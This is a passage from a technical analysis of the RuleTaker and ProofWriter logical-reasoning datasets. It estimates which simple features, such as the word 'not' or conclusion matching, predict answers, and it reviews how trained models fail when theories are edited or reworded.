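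The Iterative model's training examples contain no question to judge. The input is a theory with a fixed prompt that asks for one single-step inference, and the output is a new conclusion with its one-step proof. Suppose a theory C has the conclusions I1, I2 and I3. It then yields four training examples, where C ∪ {I1} means the theory with I1 added as another fact. The open-world theory about Charlie happens to have exactly three conclusions and fits the scheme:

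| Input | Output | Output for the Charlie theory |
|---|---|---|
| C | I1 | Charlie is kind |
| C ∪ {I1} | I2 | Charlie is young |
| C ∪ {I1, I2} | I3 | Charlie is quiet |
| C ∪ {I1, I2, I3} | None | None |

The last example teaches the model when to stop. The conclusions come in random order, except that each must come after any others its proof needs. For Charlie, this leaves only one order. The closed-world version has two more conclusions, that Erin is big and that Erin is quiet, so it yields six examples and allows several orders.

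Each output requires only one rule application, but a closed-world step can still involve a wider search. To conclude that Erin is big, the model must determine that no chain of rules proves she is kind.

The training theories for the Iterative model are the roughly 5,000 in D3's training set and about 20% of those in the training sets of D0, D1 and D2, which Tafjord and colleagues added to have more theories with few conclusions. Based on the average numbers of conclusions in the closed-world data, this should come to nearly 50,000 single-step examples, compared with about 70,000 questions in the D5 training set for the All-At-Once model. (Both totals are estimates from the published dataset sizes.)

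To answer a question, the Iterative model adds one conclusion at a time to the theory until it outputs "None", and then looks for the question or its negation among the results. The question isn't part of the input during these derivations, so its wording and polarity can't influence them, though the number of rules or other features of the theory still could. The procedure is inefficient because it derives everything that follows from the theory, even if the question needs only one step. In a few cases, the growing theory reaches T5's default limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

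### Sizes and files

Each version has about 500,000 questions in D0 to D5, plus its own versions of ParaRules and the Birds and Electricity test sets. These are the open-world figures:

| Dataset | Theories | Questions | Mean number of derived conclusions | Deepest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 26,978 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 5 |
| D1 | 12,933 | 100,014 | 1.7 | 6 |
| D2 | 9,033 | 100,010 | 3.1 | 5 |
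| D3 | 6,940 | 100,036 | 4.8 | 6 |
| D5 | 4,752 | 100,030 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Birds and Electricity | 140 | 5,270 | 1.2 | 3 |
| ParaRules | 2,403 | 40,022 | 4.3 | 5 |

D0 to D5 have slightly fewer conclusions per theory than in the closed-world version, where D5 averages 9.8. This could be because fewer negated conditions hold in the open-world version, but the theories with negation also differ between the versions, which could also affect the counts. The last column shows how much deeper a theory's conclusions can be than its questions. Even D0 has a theory with a conclusion five steps deep.

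The loading code in the Python library LogiTorch shows how the ProofWriter release is organised. The release has separate closed-world and open-world folders, and LogiTorch uses the closed-world one by default. The main files, whose names begin with "meta-", list each theory's facts (as "triples"), rules and questions. Each question has an answer, a depth ("QDep") and its proofs, with and without intermediate conclusions. The "proofDetails" field lists everything that follows from the theory. Files beginning with "meta-stage-" contain the single-step examples for the Iterative model. The open-world folder also has "meta-abduct-" files for abduction, which means finding a single missing fact that would make an unprovable statement provable.

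A copy of ProofWriter uploaded to Hugging Face by the user sileod, described in *Dataset Card for "proofwriter"*, has 845,496 rows, one per question. It has columns for the number of facts and the number of rules, so it is convenient for checking whether either number predicts the answer. The card doesn't specify which parts of the release the copy combines or whether its labels are closed-world or open-world, so anyone running this check has to find that out first.

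## Which features of the generated questions predict the answer

The published recipes for generating the questions show much of how the number of rules relates to the answer. They also suggest that other features matter more. The estimates below are calculated from the recipes and the published question counts, not from the released files.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for a dataset that is meant to test understanding. No simple feature should carry any information about the label on its own. With two labels, this means

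Pr(label = True | feature) = 0.5

for every simple feature, such as the presence of a particular word. In their example, the word "amazing" shouldn't reveal whether a film review is favourable, because a competent reader also takes account of negation and sarcasm. A random generator might seem certain to meet this standard, but RuleTaker and ProofWriter meet it only in part.

### The number of rules and facts

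Clark and colleagues take equal numbers of True and False questions from each theory. Properties of the theory alone, such as the number of rules, the number of facts and the length of the text, are the same for all its questions, so they can't separate the True ones from the False ones. If a theory with nine rules has 12 questions of each kind, knowing the number of rules still leaves True and False equally likely.

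The balance between answers is sometimes slightly off. The tiger theory has seven questions, so the most even split possible is four to three, and always giving the more common answer would then be right 57% of the time. The number of rules would help predict the answer only if the extra question had the same answer in most theories with the same number of rules, and there is no reason in the recipe to expect that.

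Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules predicts the label in SimpleLogic, and they argue that such features are inherent in logical reasoning problems. In RuleTaker, theories with more rules also prove more statements, but balancing the questions within each theory keeps the number of rules from predicting the label. Features that combine the theory with the question could still predict it. Zhang and colleagues point out that features can be combined in this way, and that nobody could list them all.

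The depth filter makes some theories much longer than others, with many more conclusions that follow from them. Clark and colleagues report about 19 sentences per theory in the half of the DMax test set without negation. If the generator draws the numbers of facts and rules uniformly from their ranges, an unfiltered theory should average only about 13 sentences. A model could therefore use length to predict which dataset a theory comes from. This would indicate something about how deep the questions go, but not which of them are True.

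### "Not" in the question

Under the closed-world assumption, the answer depends on whether the positive form of the statement has a proof and whether the question contains "not". The answer is True if exactly one of these holds.

The recipe is meant to produce equal numbers of all four combinations. If it did, half of the questions with "not" would be True, as would half of those without, so polarity alone would not predict the answer. A model would also need information about provability.

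But many theories run out of unproven statements. They never run out of proven ones, because the shallowest proof of a depth-5 fact passes through conclusions at every lower depth, so the generator can always ask its two questions per depth about proven facts. Any shortfall must therefore be among the unproven statements. For the closed-world version of ProofWriter, this gives the following estimates:

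| Dataset | Questions per theory | Upper limit | Estimated share about provable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 3.7 | 4 | 54% |
| D1 | 7.7 | 8 | 52% |
| D2 | 10.9 | 12 | 55% |
| D3 | 14.2 | 16 | 57% |
| D5 | 20.3 | 24 | 59% |

The share rises from D1 onwards, probably because the filter tends to select theories that prove a large share of the few statements their vocabulary allows. Published counts agree with the D5 estimate. In Tafjord and colleagues' D5 test set, about 12,000 of the 20,000 questions (60%) have proofs. In the original RuleTaker data, Clark and colleagues count 5,904 provable facts among about 10,000 DMax test questions from theories without negation, or 59%.

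A model can exploit this by presuming that every fact is provable and then reading the polarity. It answers True to "Anne is kind" and False to "Anne is not kind" without looking at the theory. On the closed-world D5 test set it should score about 60%. Gardner and colleagues' test for artifacts shows how clearly this departs from their standard. They calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among the n examples with the feature, and p₀ is the share expected without any bias. If about 10,000 test questions contain "not" and 60% of them are False, z is 20. A value above 2 or 3 would normally count as evidence of bias.

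The polarity shortcut should work less well on the original RuleTaker data, though only by accident. In its theories with negation, about a fifth of the facts and rule conclusions contain "not", so a proven statement can be negative. The shortcut should score about 48% on those theories, which lowers its estimated score on all of DMax to 54%.

In *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured that 51.2% of the statements with "not" in RuleTaker questions at depth 0 were True and 48.8% were False. The same arithmetic applied to D0, including the negated facts, predicts about 51% True.

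A model can also rely on "not" when nothing in the data justifies it. Li and colleagues prompted RoBERTa without training it on the task, and it classified 64.6% of the depth-0 statements with "not" as contradictions and 61.3% of the others as entailed. This tendency must have come from its earlier training. It would help slightly on closed-world D5, where more than half of the questions with "not" are False.

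The number of rules may become useful again when combined with polarity. In a D5 theory with only four unproven statements, 12 of the 16 questions are about provable facts, and the polarity shortcut answers 75% of the 16 correctly. In a theory with the full 24 questions, it answers only 50% correctly. A model could therefore use any feature that indicates how much of the theory's vocabulary remains unproven to decide when to apply the shortcut. The numbers of rules, facts and names could all be such features, but how much they add is an open question.

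### Matching the question to the rules' conclusions

A better shortcut treats a fact as provable if the theory states it or has a rule with a matching conclusion, whether or not the rule's conditions hold. Otherwise, it treats the fact as unprovable. It then uses the question's polarity to predict the answer.

In theories without negation, the shortcut gets every question about a provable fact right, because a provable fact is always either stated or the conclusion of some rule. It also gets an unprovable fact right if no rule concludes it, so it fails only on conclusions of rules that don't apply. Under the recipe, half of the questions are about provable facts, a quarter are about statements that no rule concludes, and a quarter are about conclusions of rules that don't apply, so the estimated accuracy is 75%. With the D5 proportions, 60% of the questions are about provable facts and the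 shortcut gets half of the remaining 40% right, for a total of 80%.

For the D1 theory about Anne and Gary, the shortcut correctly answers seven of the eight questions above. It gets "Anne is smart" right because no rule makes anyone smart. It gets only "Gary is not blue" wrong. A rule makes furry, smart people blue, so the shortcut predicts that Gary is blue, although he isn't smart.

Half of this shortcut is valid deduction. Any proof must end with a stated fact or a rule that has the right conclusion, so if the theory contains neither, there is no proof. This holds for every theory, however it was generated. The other half, treating a matching conclusion as proof, is a guess that tends to be right because of how the generator selects its questions.

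A model could improve on the guess by also checking that each condition of the matching rule is either a stated fact or the conclusion of another rule. It would then get "Gary is not blue" right, because no fact or rule makes Gary smart. If it kept checking conditions back to the facts, it would be searching for a proof, and there is no obvious point at which the shortcut becomes deduction. A model that always stopped after two checks would still fail on longer chains, but some of its answers would rest on sound arguments.

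Other generated benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of propositional arguments labelled True, False or Uncertain. The statement in a True or False question always occurs in the accompanying text, whereas their generator took the statements for Uncertain questions from elsewhere. They report that a rule using this difference and a difference in phrasing scores 79.6% without any reasoning, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

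Conclusion matching can't explain the trained models' high scores, though. It should get only about half of the unprovable D5 questions right, but Tafjord and colleagues' All-At-Once model, trained on closed-world D5, got 99.0% of them right. The model still made most of its few errors on the unprovable questions, about 80 out of 8,000, compared with roughly half a dozen on the 12,000 provable ones. It may sometimes default to treating a fact as provable. Unprovable questions may also be harder, because the model has to rule out every possible proof.

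### Depth and the scores below chance

RuleTaker's annotated depth is not part of the input, but it is closely linked to whether a fact is provable. Since there are about 2,000 provable questions at each depth, subtracting 2,000 from each of Clark and colleagues' counts for the DMax test set gives an estimate of the unprovable ones:

| Annotated depth | Questions | Estimated unprovable | Estimated provable share |
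|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 4,299 | 32% |
| 1 | 4,434 | 2,434 | 45% |
| 2 | 2,915 | 915 | 69% |
| 3 | 2,396 | 396 | 83% |
| 4 | 2,134 | 134 | 94% |
| 5 | 2,003 | 3 | nearly 100% |

This estimate combines two slightly different versions of the data. The depth counts come from the original RuleTaker test set, and the figure of 2,000 comes from ProofWriter's regenerated D5. The mismatch should be small, because the 5,904 provable facts in half of the original test set come to about 1,970 per depth for the whole set, and the estimated unprovable questions total 8,181, close to Tafjord and colleagues' 8,000.

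The table also supports the estimate for conclusion matching. An unprovable fact has an annotated depth of 0 if it matches no rule's conclusion, and a greater depth if it matches at least one. About 4,300 of the 8,200 unprovable questions are at depth 0. Based on these counts, conclusion matching should score about 81% on DMax overall, but only 45% at depth 1.

The provable shares largely explain why the model trained on D0 scored below chance on deeper questions. As Clark and colleagues explain, it had learned to treat every fact as false unless the text states it. If it followed this rule exactly, it would get the unprovable questions right at depth 1 and above and the provable ones wrong. Its accuracy should then equal the unprovable share:

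| Annotated depth | Estimate from the rule | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 31% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 17% | 20.4% |
| 4 | 6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 11.2% |

The estimates are three to four points too low at depths 1 to 4 and 11 points too low at depth 5. Negated conclusions may explain part of the gap. If a rule proves that Bob is not red, a model that treats him as not red by default will answer correctly without using the rule.

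When trained on D0, BERT, ESIM and RoBERTa all scored 53.5% on the whole DMax test set. BERT and RoBERTa are closely related, but ESIM is built quite differently, so the shared score suggests that the rule comes from the training data rather than the kind of network. Training on one-step questions moved the problem one step deeper. The D1 model scored 99.0% at depth 1 but only 36.8% at depth 2. The D0 model behaved the same way on ParaRules, where it scored 6.9% at depth 3 and 4.2% at depth 4.

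A model that instead treated everything as provable would score close to 100% at depth 5 and 32% at depth 0. Depth 1 is a better test of deduction than depth 5, because over half of its questions are about conclusions of rules that fail. The D3 model scored 98.5% at depth 1, so it wasn't simply treating everything as provable.

The best RuleTaker model, RoBERTa trained on DMax, makes few errors, and they follow a similar pattern. Its accuracy rises from 98.4% at depths 1 and 2 to 99.8% at depth 5, as the unprovable questions disappear. If proof length were the main difficulty, accuracy should fall with depth.

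Deep questions also resemble one another in ways that might help a model recognise them. Juran and colleagues found that ProofWriter's depth-5 questions involve only 42 combinations of the kinds of rule that a proof must use, ignoring their order, and that 85–90% of the facts in the theories are never used. Neither regularity reveals the answer by itself, but a model that relied on recognising a familiar combination of rules would seldom meet an unprovable depth-5 question on which this shortcut failed.

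### The same features under the open-world assumption

The open-world version labels every unprovable question Unknown, whatever its polarity, which makes the theory alone more informative about the answer than in the closed-world version. A D5 theory with the full 24 questions has 50% Unknown answers, while one with only four unproven statements has 25%. Properties of the theory that indicate how many statements are unproven can therefore help predict Unknown without the question. They can't separate True from False, which are balanced within each theory.

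Polarity also becomes more informative. In a theory without negation, only positive statements can have proofs, so a question without "not" is either True or Unknown, and a question with "not" is either False or Unknown. Answering True to the positive questions and False to the negated ones should score about 60% on these theories in D5, compared with 40% for always answering Unknown. A model that also answers Unknown whenever the fact is neither stated nor the conclusion of a rule should again score about 80%.

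The word "not" in a question predicts the answer much better if researchers leave out the Unknown questions. In theories without negation, every remaining positive question is True and every negated one is False, so a model can get all of them right by checking for "not". Theories with negation contain some negative facts and conclusions, which makes the cue less reliable. If a fifth of the proven statements are negative, as the original generator's settings imply, the cue should be right about 80% of the time. With equal numbers of questions from theories with and without negation, a model that uses only this cue should score about 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

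*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* leaves out the Unknown questions. *LAMBADA* (2022), which tests a method of reasoning backwards from the question, reports results both with all three labels and without Unknown. High answer accuracy on the provable questions alone is poor evidence that the models in either paper reasoned, although the estimate doesn't show that they relied on polarity. Checking the proofs or including the Unknown questions is a much better test.

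### What simple baselines can detect

Clark and colleagues ran a simple model, DECOMP, as a check. It matches words in the question with words in the theory and, in its basic form, ignores their order. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, it scored 72.5% on D0, 68.2% on D1, 58.6% on D2, 57.8% on D3 and 64.1% on DMax. These low scores rule out a shortcut that depends only on matching words.

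DECOMP's 64.1% on DMax is well below the estimated 81% for conclusion matching, but that doesn't rule out the shortcut. To use it, a model has to tell "Rough people are green" from "Green people are rough", and DECOMP can't because it ignores word order. So it probably failed to learn a shortcut that was available.

ESIM, which does process words in order, scored 100% on D0, 90.3% on D1, 87.8% on D2, 84.2% on D3 and 80.0% on DMax. The DMax score is very close to the estimate for conclusion matching, but a model that sometimes chained rules correctly could also reach it. ESIM's accuracy by depth would help decide between these explanations, since conclusion matching should do much worse at depth 1 than at depth 5, but Clark and colleagues give only its overall scores.

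A more direct check is to train a model on the questions without the theories. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) uses this method on datasets where a model has to judge whether one text supports another. On one of these datasets, a model that never saw the supporting text correctly judged that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. This kind of general knowledge doesn't help a model decide whether Gary is blue in a randomly generated theory.

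Apart from its polarity, the wording of a RuleTaker question should reveal little about the answer. *Generative Multi-hop Retrieval* (2022) counts 1,621 different questions in all of D5. The vocabulary allows 8 × 14 statements about people, 10 × 10 about the attributes of animals and 6 × 10 × 10 about relations between animals. These 812 statements and their negations make 1,624 possible questions, so nearly all of them occur. Each appears about 60 times on average, often enough for a model to memorise its typical answer. But the generator treats names and attributes interchangeably, so Gary should be no more likely to be blue than Anne.

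There seems to be no published baseline for RuleTaker or ProofWriter that was trained on the questions alone, or on features such as the number of rules. The nearest published test is by Chen and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to answer ProofWriter questions without the theories. It scored 37.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among three labels. They were testing whether prior knowledge helps, so they prompted GPT-4 without training it on the dataset, which gave it no chance to learn the generator's regularities. If the estimates are right, a classifier trained on the questions alone should reach about 60% on closed-world D5 and about 90% on the open-world questions that have proofs.

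## How trained models fail when the theory is edited or the rulebase is new

A model that relies on a shortcut should give wrong answers when an edit to the theory changes the right answer but not the feature the shortcut uses. Several groups have tried such edits, and others have tested trained models on theories with new names or hand-written rules. The models make far more errors than on the ordinary test sets. Some of these errors are consistent with a shortcut, but others could come from words, rule forms or proof lengths absent from the training data.

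### Deleting one sentence at a time

Clark and colleagues took the 5,904 provable facts from the half of the DMax test set without negation. For each sentence in a fact's theory, they made a copy of the theory without that sentence, which gave 113,978 edited theories. They called a sentence critical if every possible proof of the fact uses it. Deleting a critical sentence should change the answer from True to False, and deleting any other sentence should leave it True. In theories with "not", which they left out, a deletion can also make a fact provable.

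| Deleted sentence | Edited theories | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20,746 | False | 81.2% |
| Irrelevant | 93,232 | True | 99.6% |
| All deletions | 113,978 | mixed | 96.3% |

Because 82% of the deletions were irrelevant, a model that always answered True would score 82%, so the first row matters more than the overall 96.3%. It shows 3,895 cases in which RoBERTa correctly answered True before the deletion and still answered True after the deletion removed the proof.

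The polarity shortcut would get none of the critical deletions right, because deleting a sentence from the theory doesn't change the question. Conclusion matching would change its answer only if the deleted sentence was the only one that stated or concluded the fact. Each fact has at most one such sentence, so I calculate from the published counts that this shortcut could get at most 5,904 of the 20,746 critical deletions right, or 28%. RoBERTa got 81% right, so its answers must also depend on sentences further back in the proof. Few other results on RuleTaker are as hard to explain by a simple shortcut.

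Clark and colleagues also compared the critical sentences with those whose deletion changed the model's answer. On average, 98.7% of the sentences whose deletion changed the answer were critical, but only 86.9% of the critical sentences had this effect. The model's True answers therefore seldom depended on sentences outside the proof, though the model quite often still answered True after a critical sentence was deleted.

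The way the questions were generated may explain these failures. Suppose a fact follows by a simple chain of five rules and someone deletes the fact at the start. The chain now fails at its far end, so the question has an annotated depth of 5. By the estimate in the previous section, the DMax test set has only about three unprovable questions at that depth and about 130 at depth 4. Training data like this contains very few long chains that break at the last step, so a model could learn to treat a chain that holds for a few steps as one that holds to the end. If so, the failures should be concentrated in deep proofs, but Clark and colleagues don't report failures by depth.

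### The Electricity4 failure

The hand-written Electricity rulebases use words that do not appear in the models' training data. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent, with one column for each training set.

| Test set | Rules | Questions | D1 | D2 | D3 | DMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity1 | 5 | 162 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Electricity2 | 6 | 180 | 80.0 | 97.2 | 100 | 98.3 |
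| Electricity3 | 11 | 624 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Electricity4 | 12 | 4,224 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 86.0 | 76.7 |

On Electricity4, accuracy falls as the training questions get deeper. The D0 model, which treats every unstated fact as false, scores 91.9%, so a model can score well on this test set through a bias towards "false". The D1 model's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it reasons better than models trained on deeper questions.

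Almost all the errors Clark and colleagues found in the models trained on deeper questions came from wrongly taking a rule's conclusion to be true when its conditions were not met. This happened particularly when the subject of the question was not the subject of any condition in the rule. In the rule "If a current runs through a bell then the bell is ringing," for example, the bell is the subject of the conclusion but not of the condition. Each circuit contains only one device, which is a light bulb, a bell or a radio, so the bell can't ring in a circuit with a light bulb. Clark and colleagues attribute the errors to the training data, where unmet conclusions of this kind are very rare because of how the generator works.

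A ProofWriter theory printed by Tafjord and colleagues includes the rule "If something visits the mouse then the mouse is red." Rules like this are not rare, but the generator seldom produces a question about one failing, perhaps because such a rule fails only if no animal meets its condition, which here is visiting the mouse.

The diagnosis must be incomplete, though, because all four Electricity rulebases contain such rules. In Electricity1, for instance, the bell rings if the circuit is complete and has a bell, and the DMax model scores 96.9% on that test set. One difference is how many rules a model must check to detect that the bell is missing. In Electricity1 to 3, the bell rule requires that the circuit has a bell, and no fact or rule supports that condition if the bell is missing. In Electricity4, the bell rule requires that a current runs through the bell, which is the conclusion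 of another rule. A model can detect the missing bell only by checking that second rule's conditions as well. A model that checks conditions only against the conclusions of other rules would therefore get the first three rulebases right and the fourth wrong.

Nobody has confirmed that the DMax model works this way, and Electricity4 is also unusual in other ways. One of its rules has three conditions, while the generator produces at most two, and the third condition introduces a wire that appears nowhere else in the rule. Testing versions of Electricity4 that each change only one of these features would show which of them matters.

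The weakness isn't peculiar to RoBERTa's true/false classifier. Tafjord and colleagues tested two proof-writing models trained on D5, and both did poorly on Electricity4, with PRover answering 84.8% of the questions correctly and the All-At-Once model 83.3%. (Their Iterative model, which derives one step at a time, reached 97.1%.)

### Right answers with wrong proofs

The All-At-Once model writes a proof as well as an answer, and its scores on the two can differ. Tafjord and colleagues trained it on D3 and tested it on D5, which includes proofs of four and five steps that were absent from the training data. All figures are percentages.

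| Model and proof depth | CWA answers | CWA proofs | OWA answers | OWA proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, depth 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.8 | 94.5 |
| T5-11B, depth 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.3 | 71.4 |
| T5-11B, depth 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 93.7 | 35.1 |
| T5-large, depth 5 | 92.3 | 12.4 | 98.9 | 24.4 |

In the open-world version, the larger model answers 93.7% of the depth-5 questions correctly but produces correct proofs for only 35.1%. It may use some shortcut to reach the answers without the proofs, or it may work out what follows and fail only at writing a proof longer than any it was trained on.

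Taken alone, the proof scores suggest a problem with proof length. If the model made errors at a constant rate per step, its 93.4% at depth 3 would fall to about 89% at depth 5. It scores 27.4% instead, and the sharp fall begins just beyond the deepest proofs in its training data. When Tafjord and colleagues trained the same model on D5, it wrote 89.3% of the depth-5 proofs correctly in the closed-world version and 91.4% in the open-world version. So the model can write proofs this deep if it has been trained on them.

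That doesn't settle how the models get their answers. At depth 5, T5-large gives more correct answers but fewer correct proofs than T5-11B, which has about fourteen times as many parameters, so answers and proofs improve for different reasons. Both models write the answer before the proof, so they can't be copying it from the proof.

The depth-5 rows also contain only provable questions, so a model that assumed every long chain succeeds could do well on them by reading the polarity of the question. T5-11B doesn't assume that everything is provable, because it also gets at least 99.4% of the unprovable questions right in both versions, but few of those are likely to be long chains with one link missing. The closed-world score of 72.9% is evidence against this shortcut, since a model that always trusted a long chain would score close to 100%. In that version, T5-11B does seem to become less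 accurate when the proof is longer than those it was trained on.

Tafjord and colleagues also checked each step of the written proofs by giving the model only the sentences used in that step and asking whether the stated conclusion followed. At depth 5, only 13.8% of the closed-world questions and 16.4% of the open-world ones had a correct proof that passed. About half of the proofs that cited the right sentences in the right arrangement contained a step that failed, usually because the model had written a wrong intermediate conclusion.

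The low proof scores come mostly from the models' failure to write long proofs, and the high answer scores are consistent with both readings. One could test which reading is right by deleting the first fact in each depth-5 chain and checking whether the open-world answer changes to Unknown.

### Edits chosen by a second network

Clark and colleagues deleted every sentence once. Gaskell and colleagues instead trained a second network, called LAVA, to find edits that make a RuleTaker model answer wrongly. It can make three kinds of edit:

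- Add "not" to the question or remove it.
- Delete facts or rules.
- Replace a fact with a rule that has the fact as its conclusion and other facts from the theory as its conditions.

The last kind of edit preserves the answer as long as the other facts stay in the theory. For example, if a theory states that Dave is big, Fiona is round and Charlie is furry, LAVA can replace the first fact with "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big." The theory still implies that Dave is big, but proving it now requires applying a rule.

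Deletions have less predictable effects, so LAVA makes the same edits to the logical form of the theory and passes it to ProbLog, a symbolic reasoner, which recomputes the label. In fewer than 2% of cases, ProbLog fails because the edits have created a circular dependence through "not", and Gaskell and colleagues count those attempts as unsuccessful. Correcting the labels cut the success rates of two existing methods that swap words for synonyms from 81% and 84% of the questions to 22% and 10%, because most of the model's apparent errors were right answers to puzzles whose answer had changed.

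LAVA has access only to the probabilities that the RuleTaker model assigns to its answers. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for edits that make the model answer incorrectly. Gaskell and colleagues limited it to three deletions and three replacements per theory, because heavier editing would have produced puzzles unlike those in the training data. Their main target was a RoBERTa-large model with 99.3% accuracy on the original test set.

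| How the edits were chosen | Share of edited questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| LAVA, all three kinds | 28.6% |
| LAVA, without changing "not" in the question | 25.1% |
| LAVA, without replacing facts | 10.9% |
| LAVA, without deleting sentences | 10.0% |
| At random, all three kinds | 10.4% |

Even random edits raise the error rate from 0.7% to about 10%. LAVA succeeded nearly half the time when it made 16 attempts at each question and kept the most effective one. More than 80% of the edits that worked against one RoBERTa model also worked against a RoBERTa model of a different size. That suggests a common cause, and the shared training data is an obvious candidate.

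LAVA's success rate also rose with proof length, from 19.3% for proofs of one sentence to 30.0% for two and 47.4% for three or more. It never succeeded on questions with a proof length of zero, where the fact asked about matches neither a stated fact nor the conclusion of any rule. Conclusion matching answers these questions correctly for a valid reason. They make up 20% of the test set, which agrees with the earlier estimate of about 4,300 out of 20,192 questions.

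Gaskell and colleagues read the successful edits and found two common patterns. In one, the statement the model is asked about is also a condition of a rule. In their example, LAVA replaced the fact "Dave is big" with the rule about Fiona and Charlie, then deleted the facts that Fiona is round and Charlie is furry. Another new rule had "Dave is big" as a condition. Nothing then proved that Dave was big, but the model answered that he was. In the other pattern, LAVA deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof and the model's answer did not change. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model searches backwards from the question and stops too early. This matches the failures that Clark and colleagues found with single deletions.

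The first pattern is harder to interpret because the generator could not have produced the new rule. The generator's rules about people never mix individuals, so a model could have learned to ignore Fiona and Charlie when the question is about Dave. That shortcut would be specific to the generator and would make the model fail on the edited theory. But a model might also fail because it had never seen a rule with three people in it.

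Gaskell and colleagues found a third weakness in how the model handles rules that mix names and variables. The model struggled to tell "if someone is happy then they like John" from "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". LAVA can't create rules with variables, so it couldn't exploit this weakness.

They conclude that the model uses shortcuts but that these play a minor role, since it would otherwise have been easier to mislead. The single-deletion results support that view. Further training on the original and edited questions raised accuracy on the edited ones from 71.4% to 96.9%. However, LAVA chose those edits to fool the original model, so the figure doesn't show how well the retrained model would resist new edits.

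### One added "and", "or" or "not"

Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, tested whether models understand logical words. They generated their own theories instead of using RuleTaker or ProofWriter, with the labels True, False and Unknown. They trained each model on 50,000 examples and tested it on small groups of theories that differ by a single edit.

One group starts with the fact "Charlie is tall" and the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall," which make "Erin is kind" True. Changing the condition to "if Charlie is tall and round" makes the answer Unknown, because there is no way to infer that Charlie is round. Adding "Charlie is round" makes the answer True again. If the condition is "tall or round," the answer is True with or without the added fact. Other edits put "not" into the rule's condition or conclusion.

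The scores are weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is correct when it uses the label with the share of the label's true cases that it finds, and the average gives more weight to common labels. After training on theories with all three logical words, RoBERTa scored 1.00 on ordinary test examples and T5-large scored 0.99. The second column below shows what conclusion matching would score, calculated from the published lists of edits, assuming the edited rule is the last one in the proof.

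| Edited word | Conclusion matching (calculated) | RoBERTa | T5-large | T5-11B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| or | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| not | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The figures for people come from three computer science graduate students, who labelled 30 theories from each group. RoBERTa and T5-large score close to the calculated values for "or" and "not", and somewhat above them for "and". Their results for each label also fit the calculation. On the "and" edits, RoBERTa scores 0.89 for True and 0.88 for False but only 0.28 for Unknown. It still treats the rule's conclusion as established when one of the conditions is missing.

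The way Sanyal and colleagues generated the training data could have taught the models to do this. In the published procedure, their program first assigns truth values to statements and then builds each rule from statements with the same value. The conditions of a training rule therefore either all hold or all fail, so a model only needs to check one of them. Each statement also either always or never appears with "not" within a theory, so a model can match words and ignore "not". The edits create combinations missing from the training data, such as a rule with one condition that holds and one that doesn't.

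Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the failure to spurious correlations but argue that these can't be the only cause. They retrained RoBERTa without Unknown questions, on theories with equal numbers of True and False statements, and its average score on the edits rose from 0.47 to 0.83. They reason that balanced labels leave no statistical feature to exploit, so they attribute the remaining gap to a failure to learn the logical words. But balancing the labels doesn't change how the program builds its rules, so a model could still learn to check only one condition or to ignore "not".

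These results don't transfer directly to RuleTaker, because its training data includes many examples of the case that the RobustLR models get wrong. Half of RuleTaker's questions about unproven facts concern rules whose conditions are not met, often because only one of two conditions holds, as with "Gary is not blue" in the D1 theory above.

### New names and attributes

*FaiRR* tests models on theories that have been reworded without changing their logic. Each theory in ProofWriter's D3 has five versions with new subjects, such as "Paul" for "Charlie", five with new attributes, such as "soft" for "blue", and five with both. The paper compares Tafjord and colleagues' step-by-step model with a modular one that selects a rule, selects facts for it, and then writes a conclusion from only that rule and those facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

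| Test theories | Step-by-step model | Modular model |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| New subjects | 89.6 | 96.8 |
| New attributes | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| New subjects and attributes | 94.8 | 95.4 |

The step-by-step model's accuracy drops most when the subjects are new. It falls to 79.1% on questions that need one rule and 72.7% on those that need three, but stays at 98.9% on unprovable questions. This pattern is consistent with the model failing to derive some conclusions, because in the open-world version a missing conclusion makes the answer Unknown.

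Some of the errors are easy to trace. Given only "Chris is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are quiet," the model correctly writes that Chris is quiet. When the theory also states that Steve is blue, the model writes "Dave is quiet." It applies the right rule but replaces an unfamiliar name with Dave, which isn't in the theory but is one of the eight names in the training data.

*FaiRR* attributes the difference between the models to spurious correlations involving the subject. A simpler description of the error about Dave is that the model copies unfamiliar names unreliably. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain everything, since the step-by-step model does better when the attributes are also new.

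### Telling a shortcut from an unfamiliar puzzle

An error is evidence of a shortcut learned from the generator if it follows a regularity in the generated data and the edit adds nothing else new. Single deletions come closest to meeting both conditions. The edited theory has the same vocabulary and is one sentence shorter. Deleting an irrelevant sentence does almost no harm, so neither the wording nor the length can explain the errors. The errors also all involve treating a long chain as complete, which the question recipe favours. Errors that follow the deletion of facts at the far end of Gaskell and colleagues' proofs also belong in this category.

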